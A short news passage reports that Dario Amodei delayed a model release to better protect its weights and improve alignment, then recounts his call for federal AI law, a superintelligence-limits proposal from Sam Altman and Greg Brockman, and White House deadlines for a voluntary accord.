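Amodei said the delay was mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. Protecting weights mostly guards against theft, so part of the delay reflects fear of rivals and criminals. The alignment work suggests some fear of losing control.

In the same essay, Amodei argued that voluntary steps are not enough and called for federal law. He wants companies to assess a model's risks before training it, and regulators to be able to block its release. Within hours, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Three days later, the White House set its deadlines for the accord, which remains voluntary.
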